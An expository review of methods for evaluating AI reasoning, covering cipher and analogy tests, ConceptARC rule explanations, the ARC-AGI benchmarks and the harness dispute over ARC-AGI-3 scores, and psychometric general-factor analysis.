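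With the 13-place cipher, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but encoded only 21%. Encoding and decoding are the same operation in this cipher, because the alphabet has 26 letters and moving 13 places forwards has the same effect as moving 13 places back. A person who had learned the procedure would presumably do about equally well at both. The difference for GPT-4 is that decoding produces English, while encoding produces an improbable string of letters. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so an inability to spell is unlikely to explain the gap, even though language models process text in chunks rather than letters.

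GPT-4 also recalled facts more accurately when it had more training data about them. It gave the right birthday for 99% of the public figures mentioned most online, but only 23% of those mentioned least.

These results are for a 2023 model. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. It was much better at rare tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words (99.9% correct) almost as accurately as from the first letters (100%). But its decoding accuracy still fell from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely.

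The team also counted the "thinking tokens", the pieces of text that o1-preview produced before answering. The model used far more of them for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although its scores were almost identical. Measuring a system's effort can therefore reveal a behavioural signature that its scores no longer show. Psychologists use people's response times in a similar way.

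People also find sentences easier to read and remember than shuffled words, so a preference for likely text is not unique to machines. But it seems less human for that preference to affect a task with a fixed procedure so much, and for the wrong answers to be so fluent. o1-preview is now two years old, so its scores are a poor guide to newer models. The method is still useful because McCoy and colleagues predicted where the errors would occur before they looked for them.

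### Analogies in altered alphabets

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) tested whether language models could apply a familiar kind of reasoning to unfamiliar material. Lewis and Mitchell reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave analogy puzzles to 263 people and three GPT models. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets and did about equally well on each. GPT-4 averaged 45% and GPT-3 49%, and both did much worse when the alphabet was unfamiliar. On the hardest puzzles, which combined several complications, people got only 26% right and GPT-4 about 20%.

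The dispute described in the first section was about whether the models failed at analogy or only at counting. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) tested this by letting a version of GPT-4 write and run computer code. Without being told to, it used code to find each letter's position in the new alphabet, and then did about as well as people. Of its remaining mistakes, 46% followed a simpler rule that fitted the example, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's data. The counting explanation is therefore fairly convincing for these puzzles.

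It does not work as well for a second test by Lewis and Mitchell. The solver has to complete the pattern in a grid of numbers with one missing. In the original version the gap was always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell put it elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could say where the missing number was in all nine trial grids, so it had not simply overlooked the gap. Replacing the numbers with symbols made little difference to people or models.

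The training goal may explain this, because a system trained to predict the next word normally continues a text from its end rather than filling a gap in the middle. In a third test, GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories was analogous to a given story. In data from Webb's team, it was right for 16 of 18 stories when the correct choice came first, but for only 11 when the correct choice came second. People did not show this order effect in Lewis and Mitchell's experiment.

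None of these models had the extra training in reasoning that o1-preview received. By 2025, reasoning models did well enough on abstract puzzles that researchers became more interested in how the models reached their correct answers.

### Right answers from unintended rules

ConceptARC is a set of coloured-grid puzzles, based on Chollet's ARC but simpler. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule depends on one basic concept, such as inside and outside. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) still found a large gap between GPT-4 and people on these puzzles.

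Two years later, Mitchell's group gave 480 of these puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (Beger, Yi and colleagues, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, 2025). The models received each grid as a table of numbers, each standing for a colour. o3 got up to 77% of the puzzles right, compared with 73% for people in an earlier study.

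The group also asked the models to state the rules they had found and compared these with people's rules. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, settle ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fitted all the examples, but the colour numbers were arbitrary and people never saw them. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of the row. Claude looked for the numbers that occurred least often and took the second smallest, which happened to be correct.

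In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell summarises the result as people stating the intended rule for about 90% of their correct answers and the models for about 70%. The paper's more detailed figures make the difference less certain. About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. But the group could not classify another 19% or so of the people's rules, often because they were unclear. Without those, people stated the intended rule about 91% of the time. If all of them were unintended, the figure would be 74%, close to the models' results. That extreme is unlikely, because the wording of the rules also supports the main result. People mostly mentioned objects and shapes, while the models mentioned cells, rows and values.

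The format of the puzzles is a more serious problem. People saw coloured pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would use the same shortcuts with tables of numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that they are criticising others' claims that high scores on these same tables are evidence of human-like abstraction. The stated rules show that the scores alone can't support those claims.

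An unintended rule can still be a good one. Any small set of examples fits more than one rule, and the "intended" rule is the one a person would choose, so the comparison partly measures agreement with people. Still, some rules apply more widely than others. If a tester renumbered the colours, Gemini's rule could give a different answer to the same picture, but "remove the top and bottom objects" would give the same one.

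*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how widely a model can apply a rule, using 1,600 newly generated puzzles with ten test grids each instead of the usual few. The study tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. It did well on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83%) and badly on those that required counting (33%) or judging whether things were the same or different (36%).

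Solving one grid but not the next suggests that a model has found only part of the rule, though random slips can produce the same result. A solver that understood every rule but slipped at random on one grid in ten would get all ten grids right in only 35% of the puzzles. The main experiment did not include people, so we don't know how many puzzles they would complete.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network called VARC, which had no earlier experience of text or pictures. It solved 18% of the test grids when it had three examples of each puzzle to learn from, and 77% when it had 24. The language models, which had seen only three examples, all scored below 77%. We would expect this from Griffiths's argument, because VARC had no earlier training to give it strong expectations about what a puzzle was likely to require.

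### Patterns that people cannot see

Gemini's use of the colour numbers has a parallel in image recognition. A tiny alteration to an image can completely change a program's answer, as Firestone's example of the orange and the power drill showed. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that programs fooled by these adversarial images are often still responding to real features of the images.

Researchers slightly altered a photograph of a dog so that a trained network classified it as a cat, though to a person it was still obviously a dog. They labelled it "cat" and did the same with other photographs to build a training set whose labels looked wrong to any human. Then they trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs. It recognised cats and other things far more often than expected by chance.

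The new network could have learned this only from the alterations, which must therefore contain patterns that also occur in photographs of real cats. These patterns are invisible to people but useful for classifying pictures. The original network's answer was wrong by our standards, but it responded to a real regularity in the data. The patterns are fragile, because a tiny change to a picture can add or remove them. But the network's training rewarded correct labels, whether or not the network used the features that people use.

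### Abilities that a test hides

A model's answers can also understate its abilities. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested language models on pairs of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They asked the models which sentence was better English, and separately measured which one the models treated as more probable. Millière and Rathkopf report that the second method gave different and often better results, across models of different sizes. A model could assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence and still give the wrong answer when asked about it.

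Answering the question requires grammar and an auxiliary demand, the ability to judge sentences. Children also speak grammatically long before they can answer questions about grammar. But testers can read the probability of a sentence directly from many language models, while they usually can't measure directly how probable a person finds it. For some abilities, this makes an auxiliary demand easier to bypass in a machine than in a child.

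When ConceptARC puzzles were shown as pictures instead of tables, o3 got only 29% of the answers right, even with software tools to analyse the pictures, but it stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini stated the intended rule for 24% but produced the correct grid for only 6%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid. The score understated their grasp of the rules in this format, whereas it had overstated it with tables.

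Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer because it has done too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the tester allows before it answers. In one test, someone tried to put glow sticks into jars and needed larger jars, and the model had to fill in what was too big. After a few repetitions it preferred "jars", which makes no sense because jars that were too big wouldn't need replacing with larger ones. After more repetitions it switched to "glow sticks". The network and the question were the same both times, so the first answer alone would have been poor evidence of what the model could do.

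### What an odd error proves

Critics often take strange errors as proof that a model never understood the task. On this view, the model recalls answers to similar questions and adapts them, a process the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval". The apocalypse sentence could well be an example, since it is something a person might write but has little to do with the coded message.

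Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that every intelligent system finds some tasks easy and others almost impossible, depending on how it is built and how it came about. People learn language easily but are poor at abstract logic, hold very little in working memory and soon forget what they learn. Optical illusions are perhaps the best human example. In a well-known one, two equally long lines have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions, and one looks longer even to someone who has just measured both. To a machine that never made this mistake, people might seem unable to build houses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that even an outstanding intelligence will sometimes fail at tasks that seem obvious to us, so such errors alone do not show that a system lacks general intelligence. They also would not infer broad abilities from an excellent score on one kind of test.

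They are right that a single odd error proves little, but their reply, like any excuse for failure, has to be checked. An error's importance depends on how many goals the weakness behind it would block. The illusion blocks hardly any, because we can use a ruler. We can't judge from a machine's error alone whether it is equally harmless.

An error is easier to interpret if we know whether it is systematic. When Beger and colleagues ran the same 48 puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, although the overall rates were stable. A single bizarre rule may therefore be an accident, so a steady rate of unintended rules is better evidence about the model. McCoy and colleagues' evidence is stronger, because they predicted the pattern from the training goal and then found it in several unrelated tasks.

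The error should also persist when testers remove auxiliary demands. GPT-4's failures with shuffled alphabets largely disappeared when it could count with code, but its failures with a different cipher mostly persisted. McCoy and colleagues asked it to replace each letter with the one to its right on a keyboard, and it got no sentence completely right. Because GPT-4 has never used a keyboard, they then included the layout in the question, and it got 1% of sentences right. When they listed the replacement for every letter, so that it had nothing to work out about keyboards, it got 12% right. Its typical number of wrong letters per sentence fell from 18 to 8 to 4 across the three versions. Some of the difficulty was therefore a lack of information, but GPT-4 also had trouble reliably applying a simple list of replacements.

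An error is most informative when it predicts failures elsewhere. If a model relies on the numbers that stand for colours, it should do worse when someone changes those numbers, including on new puzzles. Beger and colleagues report preliminary experiments that suggest models depend on the usual numbering in the original ARC puzzles and their successor. The line illusion, by contrast, predicts very little about how well someone plays chess or cooks.

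Mitchell recommends similar habits to anyone who evaluates an unfamiliar mind. Testers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in it, vary the test materials to see whether an ability is robust, and be curious about the mechanism behind it. Above all, they should be sceptical of every explanation, including their own, and design control experiments to rule out alternatives. She illustrates this with a long dispute about babies. In 2007, researchers showed babies a puppet trying to climb a hill. A second puppet helped it up and a third pushed it down, and the babies then mostly reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others.

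In 2012, a second team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the scene with the helper. When this team made it bounce in the other scene instead, the babies preferred the puppet that had pushed it down. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new scenes might have hidden the climber's goal. Then 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment in 2024 with many more babies and found no significant preference. Mitchell thinks such exchanges are essential and complains that they are rare in AI research. Her argument with Webb's team about counting is one of the few good examples, and both sides learned something from it.

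### Training or substrate

Even an error that passes all these tests may be unrelated to the substrate. GPT-4's trouble with unlikely sentences reflects its training goal, and its knowledge of birthdays reflects its training data. The patterns in Ilyas's images were in the photographs before any network was trained on them. Gemini could use the colour numbers only because the testers supplied them.

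Training can also make a machine look more human. Centaur is an existing language model that was trained further on more than ten million decisions people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It then predicted people's choices well in many kinds of experiment. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue that this is not evidence of human-like mechanisms, because the training rewarded agreement with people. On one standard task about learning from rewards, they found that other language models could match people about as closely as Centaur did when given only information about the task. If training can produce human-like choices without a human-like mechanism, it can also produce strange errors that the machine's substrate does not make necessary.

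Griffiths's argument does not depend on the substrate either. Griffiths expects a machine to resemble us if it faces the same limits, and gives the example of a space probe with little power and a slow connection to Earth. The probe would have to learn quickly, think with little computation and choose carefully what to report, although its chips might be much like those in a data centre. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft, suggests measuring how far a system's constraints are from human ones separately from how capable it is. A capable system could then have constraints near to or far from ours, whatever it was made of.

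The clearest exception is copying. Engineers can make an exact copy of a trained network because its knowledge is stored as numbers, and nobody can do that with a brain. Another possible exception is the limit on how much computation a network can do in one pass. Theoretical work that Millière and Rathkopf cite shows that the usual kind of language model can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, however good its training. This limit comes from the network's organisation, which is part of the substrate. Writing out intermediate steps helps a model overcome it, so the limit affects how a model solves a problem more than whether it can.

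Mondorf and colleagues trained two small networks on the same puzzles, which came close to changing the substrate while keeping the training the same. One network passes each grid through ten layers, and the other uses the same two layers repeatedly. The second scored much lower overall, but largely the same concepts were hard for both, with a correlation of 0.84. The difference in organisation apparently affected the pattern of errors less than what the networks had in common. But both are neural networks running on chips, and some concepts may be hard for any learner. A stronger test would give the same training to a very different kind of learner, but the obvious candidates are people and animals, which already have bodies, past experience and expectations of their own.

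## Tests made of unfamiliar puzzles: the ARC series

People, animals and machines bring different past experience to a test. One way to reduce its influence is to set puzzles that none of them has seen before, so that they have to learn something during the test instead of remembering an answer. François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) on this principle in 2019, to go with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

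### What the puzzles assume

Each ARC puzzle has a few example pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that changes the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The simpler ConceptARC puzzles have the same form. Every ARC puzzle has its own rule, and the grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours.

In a made-up example, the first grid of the first pair is black, with a blue square of four cells and a single red cell near the top. In the second grid of that pair, the red cell is gone and the blue square is on the bottom row. In the next pair, a green bar of three cells drops to the bottom and a single blue cell disappears, so the rule can't be "keep whatever is blue". The new grid contains a red shape of five cells and a yellow square of four. Most people would probably think the rule was to keep the largest shape,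 so they would remove the yellow square and drop the red shape. But "remove single cells and drop everything else" also fits both pairs, so a careful designer would add a third pair with two shapes larger than a single cell.

To solve this puzzle, one has to see touching cells of the same colour as one object, compare sizes and have some idea of falling. Chollet designed the puzzles to rely on such knowledge because psychologists think every human has it from early in life. This "core knowledge" covers objects, small numbers, simple geometry such as inside and outside, and the idea that some things pursue goals. The puzzles avoid language and cultural conventions, such as green for "go".

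This choice ties the test to humans. If someone scrambled the cells of every ARC grid in the same way, like the image in LeCun's example, the rules would be just as regular, but people would see scattered dots instead of objects and would probably fail almost every puzzle.

The designers also choose puzzles that people can solve and machines can't. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's competition, describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI". People would likewise do badly on a test built from tasks that are easy for AI and hard for humans. A low ARC score may therefore show that a system lacks something people have, but it is a poor measure of the system's general intelligence.

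### The first two versions

The original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, were difficult for AI for years. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run competitions on the puzzles, describes their history in its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered without reasoning first did badly, no matter how much text they were trained on. In December 2024, Chollet announced that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computing power.

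ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with rules that take several steps to work out. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the originals. The winning team in that year's competition scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 competition and the best reached 91.25%.

Some of this progress may not reflect learning during the test. A developer can have a model write new puzzles in the style of ARC, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, few rules in the real test would still be new to the model. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids made of numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours, the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which are the colours ARC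 uses for those numbers. This detail revealed more about the model's training than its score did.

A system can also do well at ARC without being general. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a small network, trained only on ARC data, that solved about 76% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Training it and generating its answers took just over four hours on one graphics chip. The network presumably can't do anything else. Unlike Chollet's definition, a percentage score doesn't take that much specialised practice into account.

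### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes are no advantage.

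Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the game, and later ones combine what the player has learned. To get far, a player has to explore, work out the goal, and form a world model, an internal representation it can use to predict the results of its actions.

The designers tried to make the games different from one another and from existing video games. In one check, which resembles Kolmogorov complexity, they considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They also required that random play almost never win a level after the first. They published 25 games and kept the other 110 private. The private games are harder, and the public ones give little idea of what is in them.

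ARC Prize tested the candidate games on nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco. It paid them a fee for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. By saying that humans can solve 100% of the games, ARC Prize means that somebody solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. The figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete wins in 342 attempts at the public games, or about 42%. All ten people who tried one of these games finished it, but only two of the 12 who tried another did.

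The same caution applies to the previous version, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that the average person who tried a puzzle had at most a 53% chance of solving it.

### Scoring by the number of moves

The score depends on how many moves a player needs as well as on how many levels it completes. If the player takes *a* moves on a level, and the median person who completed that level took *h*, then:

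level score = (h / a)²

If the median person took 10 moves to finish a level, a system that takes 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A system that beats the median can get slightly more than full marks for a level, but not for a whole game.

The second level has twice the weight of the first, the third has three times the weight, and so on. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. A system that matches the median on the first two levels, takes twice as many moves on the third and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 0.75) / 21, or about 18%.

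Counting moves is meant to distinguish players that understand a game from those that try everything. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that does no learning. It keeps a map of the screens it has reached and systematically tries moves it has not tried yet. In six preview games it typically solved 30 of 52 levels, far more than the language models of the time. A player who understands a game needs to explore less of it. But the formula counts only moves in the game, so it does not limit how much computation a system does between them.

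A forum user called momom2 objects that people score 100% by definition, that squaring the ratio penalises anything below human efficiency, and that the average person would probably score between 40% and 80%. OpenAI later estimated 48% for the average tester on the public games, so a system that scores 50% may be doing about as well as an average person. The human baseline is the median among players who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who failed. The first version of the scoring was stricter because it used the second-best player. ARC Prize switched to the median after finding a level in which an unlucky early choice could ruin a player's score, but the change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

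### How the harness changed the scores

No leading model scored above 0.5% at launch, so these details hardly mattered for the first AI results. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* attributed the low scores to the models' reasoning. The models identified what a key did but did not turn it into a general rule, or they mistook the game for Tetris or Frogger. Sometimes they won a level by luck and carried a false theory into the next one. GPT-5.5 often produced the right idea but failed to settle on it.

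OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers a different explanation for this kind of failure. The company examined games played by a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on private games. It found much of the cause in the harness, the software around a model that sets its tools, its memory between steps and what it sees. ARC Prize's harness worked like this:

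1. It sent the model the current screen as text, with a record of earlier screens, moves and short notes.
2. The model reasoned in private and replied with its next move and any notes.
3. The harness made the move and kept the reply, but discarded the private reasoning.
4. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part.

At every move the model had to work out the game again from its old moves and notes. It also lost the old moves fairly soon, because the record could hold only about 40 screens, even with one character for each of a screen's 4,096 cells. People take about 50 moves to finish one level of a public game, so the start of such a level could drop out of the record before the model reached the end.

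OpenAI's harness changes the last two steps. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, it replaces older material with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with ARC Prize's harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's, and it produced about a sixth as much text with OpenAI's. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the model and games were the same, so the harness is the obvious explanation for the difference.

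ARC Prize then tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The alternative, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations. The table also includes the December 2026 results that Faisal gives for three newer models.

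| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, and the harness can't explain it.

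ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned before each move. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at the low setting and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Extra reasoning presumably helped under the standard harness because Astra had to keep redoing earlier reasoning.

Yet even with its reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, compared with 35.2% with the standard harness. At that setting, Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to preserve, so better access to earlier screens and moves may explain most of the gap. OpenAI's headline figure for GPT-5.6 Sol also combines both changes, so it does not show how much each contributed.

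### Which score should count

ARC Prize wants a minimal interface that is the same for every model. This makes it easier to compare companies and prevents people from building their own understanding of the games into the harness. In an early trial, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to win with the minimal interface.

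OpenAI replies that benchmarks rarely measure a model alone. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products let them do so. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions it was not trained for.

The Duke trial is a good argument against harnesses designed for particular games, but a general-purpose memory contains no advice about any game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet drew the same distinction in his response to OpenAI. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every programmer who uses the model. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

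If one of the San Francisco testers forgot every thought after each key press, and had only a log of recent screens and a few short notes, they would probably do very badly. No psychologist would conclude that they couldn't learn games. ARC Prize writes that people and AI received identical information. That may be true of the instructions, but the human testers could also remember their earlier thoughts.

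ARC Prize could fairly answer that a clever person who knew about the forgetting would write excellent notes. Coping with a strange handicap is part of general intelligence, and the standard harness partly measures it. Memory is also harder to separate from learning than eyesight or control of the hands. If a system's own memory were bad, it would deserve a low score on a test of learning. But here the testers' software removed the memories, so the adapter score is better evidence of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. The standard score measures how well it copes when it has to rely on its own notes.

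ARC Prize can't read the private reasoning that the adapter preserves, so it knows less about how the model got its best scores, which is a disadvantage for anyone studying an unfamiliar mind.

Perception is a second auxiliary demand that may have affected the scores, because people saw coloured pictures while models in the July harness received text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines results on ARC-AGI-3. The *ARC-AGI-3* report disagrees, because Opus 4.6 could win a game in the usual format once it had the right strategy. Astra's near-perfect scores suggest that perception is no longer much of an obstacle for the strongest models, though it may have been for weaker ones.

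### Astra's way of playing

In the adapter run with maximum reasoning, which scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from AI, because it thought that even an AI able to finish a game would need much more exploration. Programs that try everything still do, but once the best models understand how a game works, they usually finish it in about as many moves as people.

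Astra is efficient in the number of moves it makes, but not in cost. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses, and estimates that the energy their brains used on a game cost less than a tenth of a cent.

Astra also invented a shorthand for its notes. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms in the game. Another note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records that the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Other models write similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and compact. A person would be more likely to look at the picture and remember roughly where things were.

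The shorthand may have more to do with Astra's situation than with an unfamiliar kind of mind. A player that can keep only its notes has a good reason to make them short and exact, and chess players use a similar notation to record their games. The human testers had no notepad and didn't need one. It would be interesting to have people play one move a day with only a notebook to remind them of the game. If they also invented a shorthand, that would suggest Astra's came more from the harness than from Astra itself.

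ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code, in a third harness called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around. It then wrote others to deal with combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Together, these programs are a world model that people can read. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

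### After the top score

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent, and had said at launch that a top score would not prove this. The real world is much more complex and open-ended than the games, which have fixed rules, definite goals and the same small format. Fifty-five such games cover only a few kinds of goal and environment.

The 2026 competition gives another reason for caution, because it shows that a system built for such games can play them well. The winner on ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, according to Faisal, even though entries had to run offline on one graphics chip for at most nine hours. The competition used a different set of private games, so this score is not directly comparable with Astra's 62.7%. The same score is more impressive from a general-purpose model, unless its developer trained it on many similar games.

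When ARC Prize released the human results, it concluded from machines' low scores that AGI did not yet exist, and wrote that "This dataset is the receipt." Turing drew no such conclusion from failure in the imitation game. A gap between people and machines supports ARC Prize's conclusion only if it comes from a missing ability, and ARC Prize's harness caused part of this gap. The conclusion may still have been right, but the scores were weaker evidence for it than they seemed.

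ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. A human baseline may be harder to establish for these tasks, because people differ far more in how often they invent something than in whether they can spot a simple pattern, such as a shape falling to the bottom of a grid.

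## Statistical studies of ability across many tests

### The general factor in people

The ARC puzzles and games are all much alike, so even a perfect score leaves open what else a system can do. Psychologists who study people usually give many different tests and look at how the scores go together. Here is a made-up example with five people and three tests:

| Person | Vocabulary | Rotating shapes | Remembering digits |
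|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Ben | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Carla | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Dev | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Eli | 4 | 4 | 6 |

People who do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. The correlation measures how strong this tendency is, from 0 (none) to 1 (one score exactly predicts the other), and it is negative if high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. Each pair of tests in the table has a correlation of 0.5, which is close to the real figure for people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives that figure as 0.45 to 0.50 on average.

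To explain the pattern, psychologists suppose that every score depends partly on one hidden quantity, called the general factor or g, and partly on something specific to that test. If g has a correlation of 0.71 with each test, any two tests will have a correlation of 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. In the table, g accounts for 0.71², or about half, of the variation in scores. In real human data it usually accounts for 40% to 50%.

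The other half leaves plenty of room for people to be better at some tests than at others. Carla, for example, is the best of the five with shapes and digits but only average at vocabulary.

A general factor can also appear without any general ability, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out more than a century ago. Suppose the mind has many small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about half of their abilities, so their scores have a correlation of about 0.5, as in the table. The same ambiguity applies to studies of the general factor in animals.

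### Why a human test may not work for machines

Raven's matrices are a well-known test of reasoning. Each item is a grid of patterns with one missing, and the test-taker picks the pattern that completes it. Although the test requires hardly any knowledge, people who do well on it tend to do well on many other mental tests, which makes the score useful.

This usefulness does not automatically carry over to machines. *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo's chapter for the OECD, reports that each time AI researchers got hold of a new type of intelligence test, including Raven's matrices, they built a system that excelled at it but could do nothing else. Building these systems took less and less time, though more and more computing power.

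Psychologists can compare two groups on a test only if the test has measurement invariance. This means that each item depends on the ability being tested to the same extent in both groups, and is equally hard for people of the same ability in either group. An arithmetic problem written in English fails this condition if one group is still learning English.

Suppose a person and a program each solve six of ten matrix problems, arranged from easy to hard for people. The person probably solved most of the first six. The program solved numbers 1, 3, 5, 8, 9 and 10, because its programmers had anticipated the rules behind those. Only the person's score is a good guide to performance on another easy matrix problem or a vocabulary test.

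Checking for measurement invariance requires scores from many members of both groups, and it is hard to say what group a machine belongs to. People and dogs form natural populations, but a population of AI systems is whatever set of programs a researcher chooses to include. We know that today's general-purpose models can do much more than solve matrix puzzles because people have tried them on other tasks.

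### Human test batteries for AI

Hendrycks and colleagues test a wide range of abilities instead of relying on one. They took their ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built up from more than a century of correlations between tests. Each ability is worth ten points:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
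| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Psychologists chose the tests in the battery before the systems existed, so a developer can't pass by picking tests that suit its system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts this as a strength, but notes that a system can pass the battery without transferring its abilities to new conditions. This is a serious gap, because a general intelligence has to cope with unfamiliar environments.

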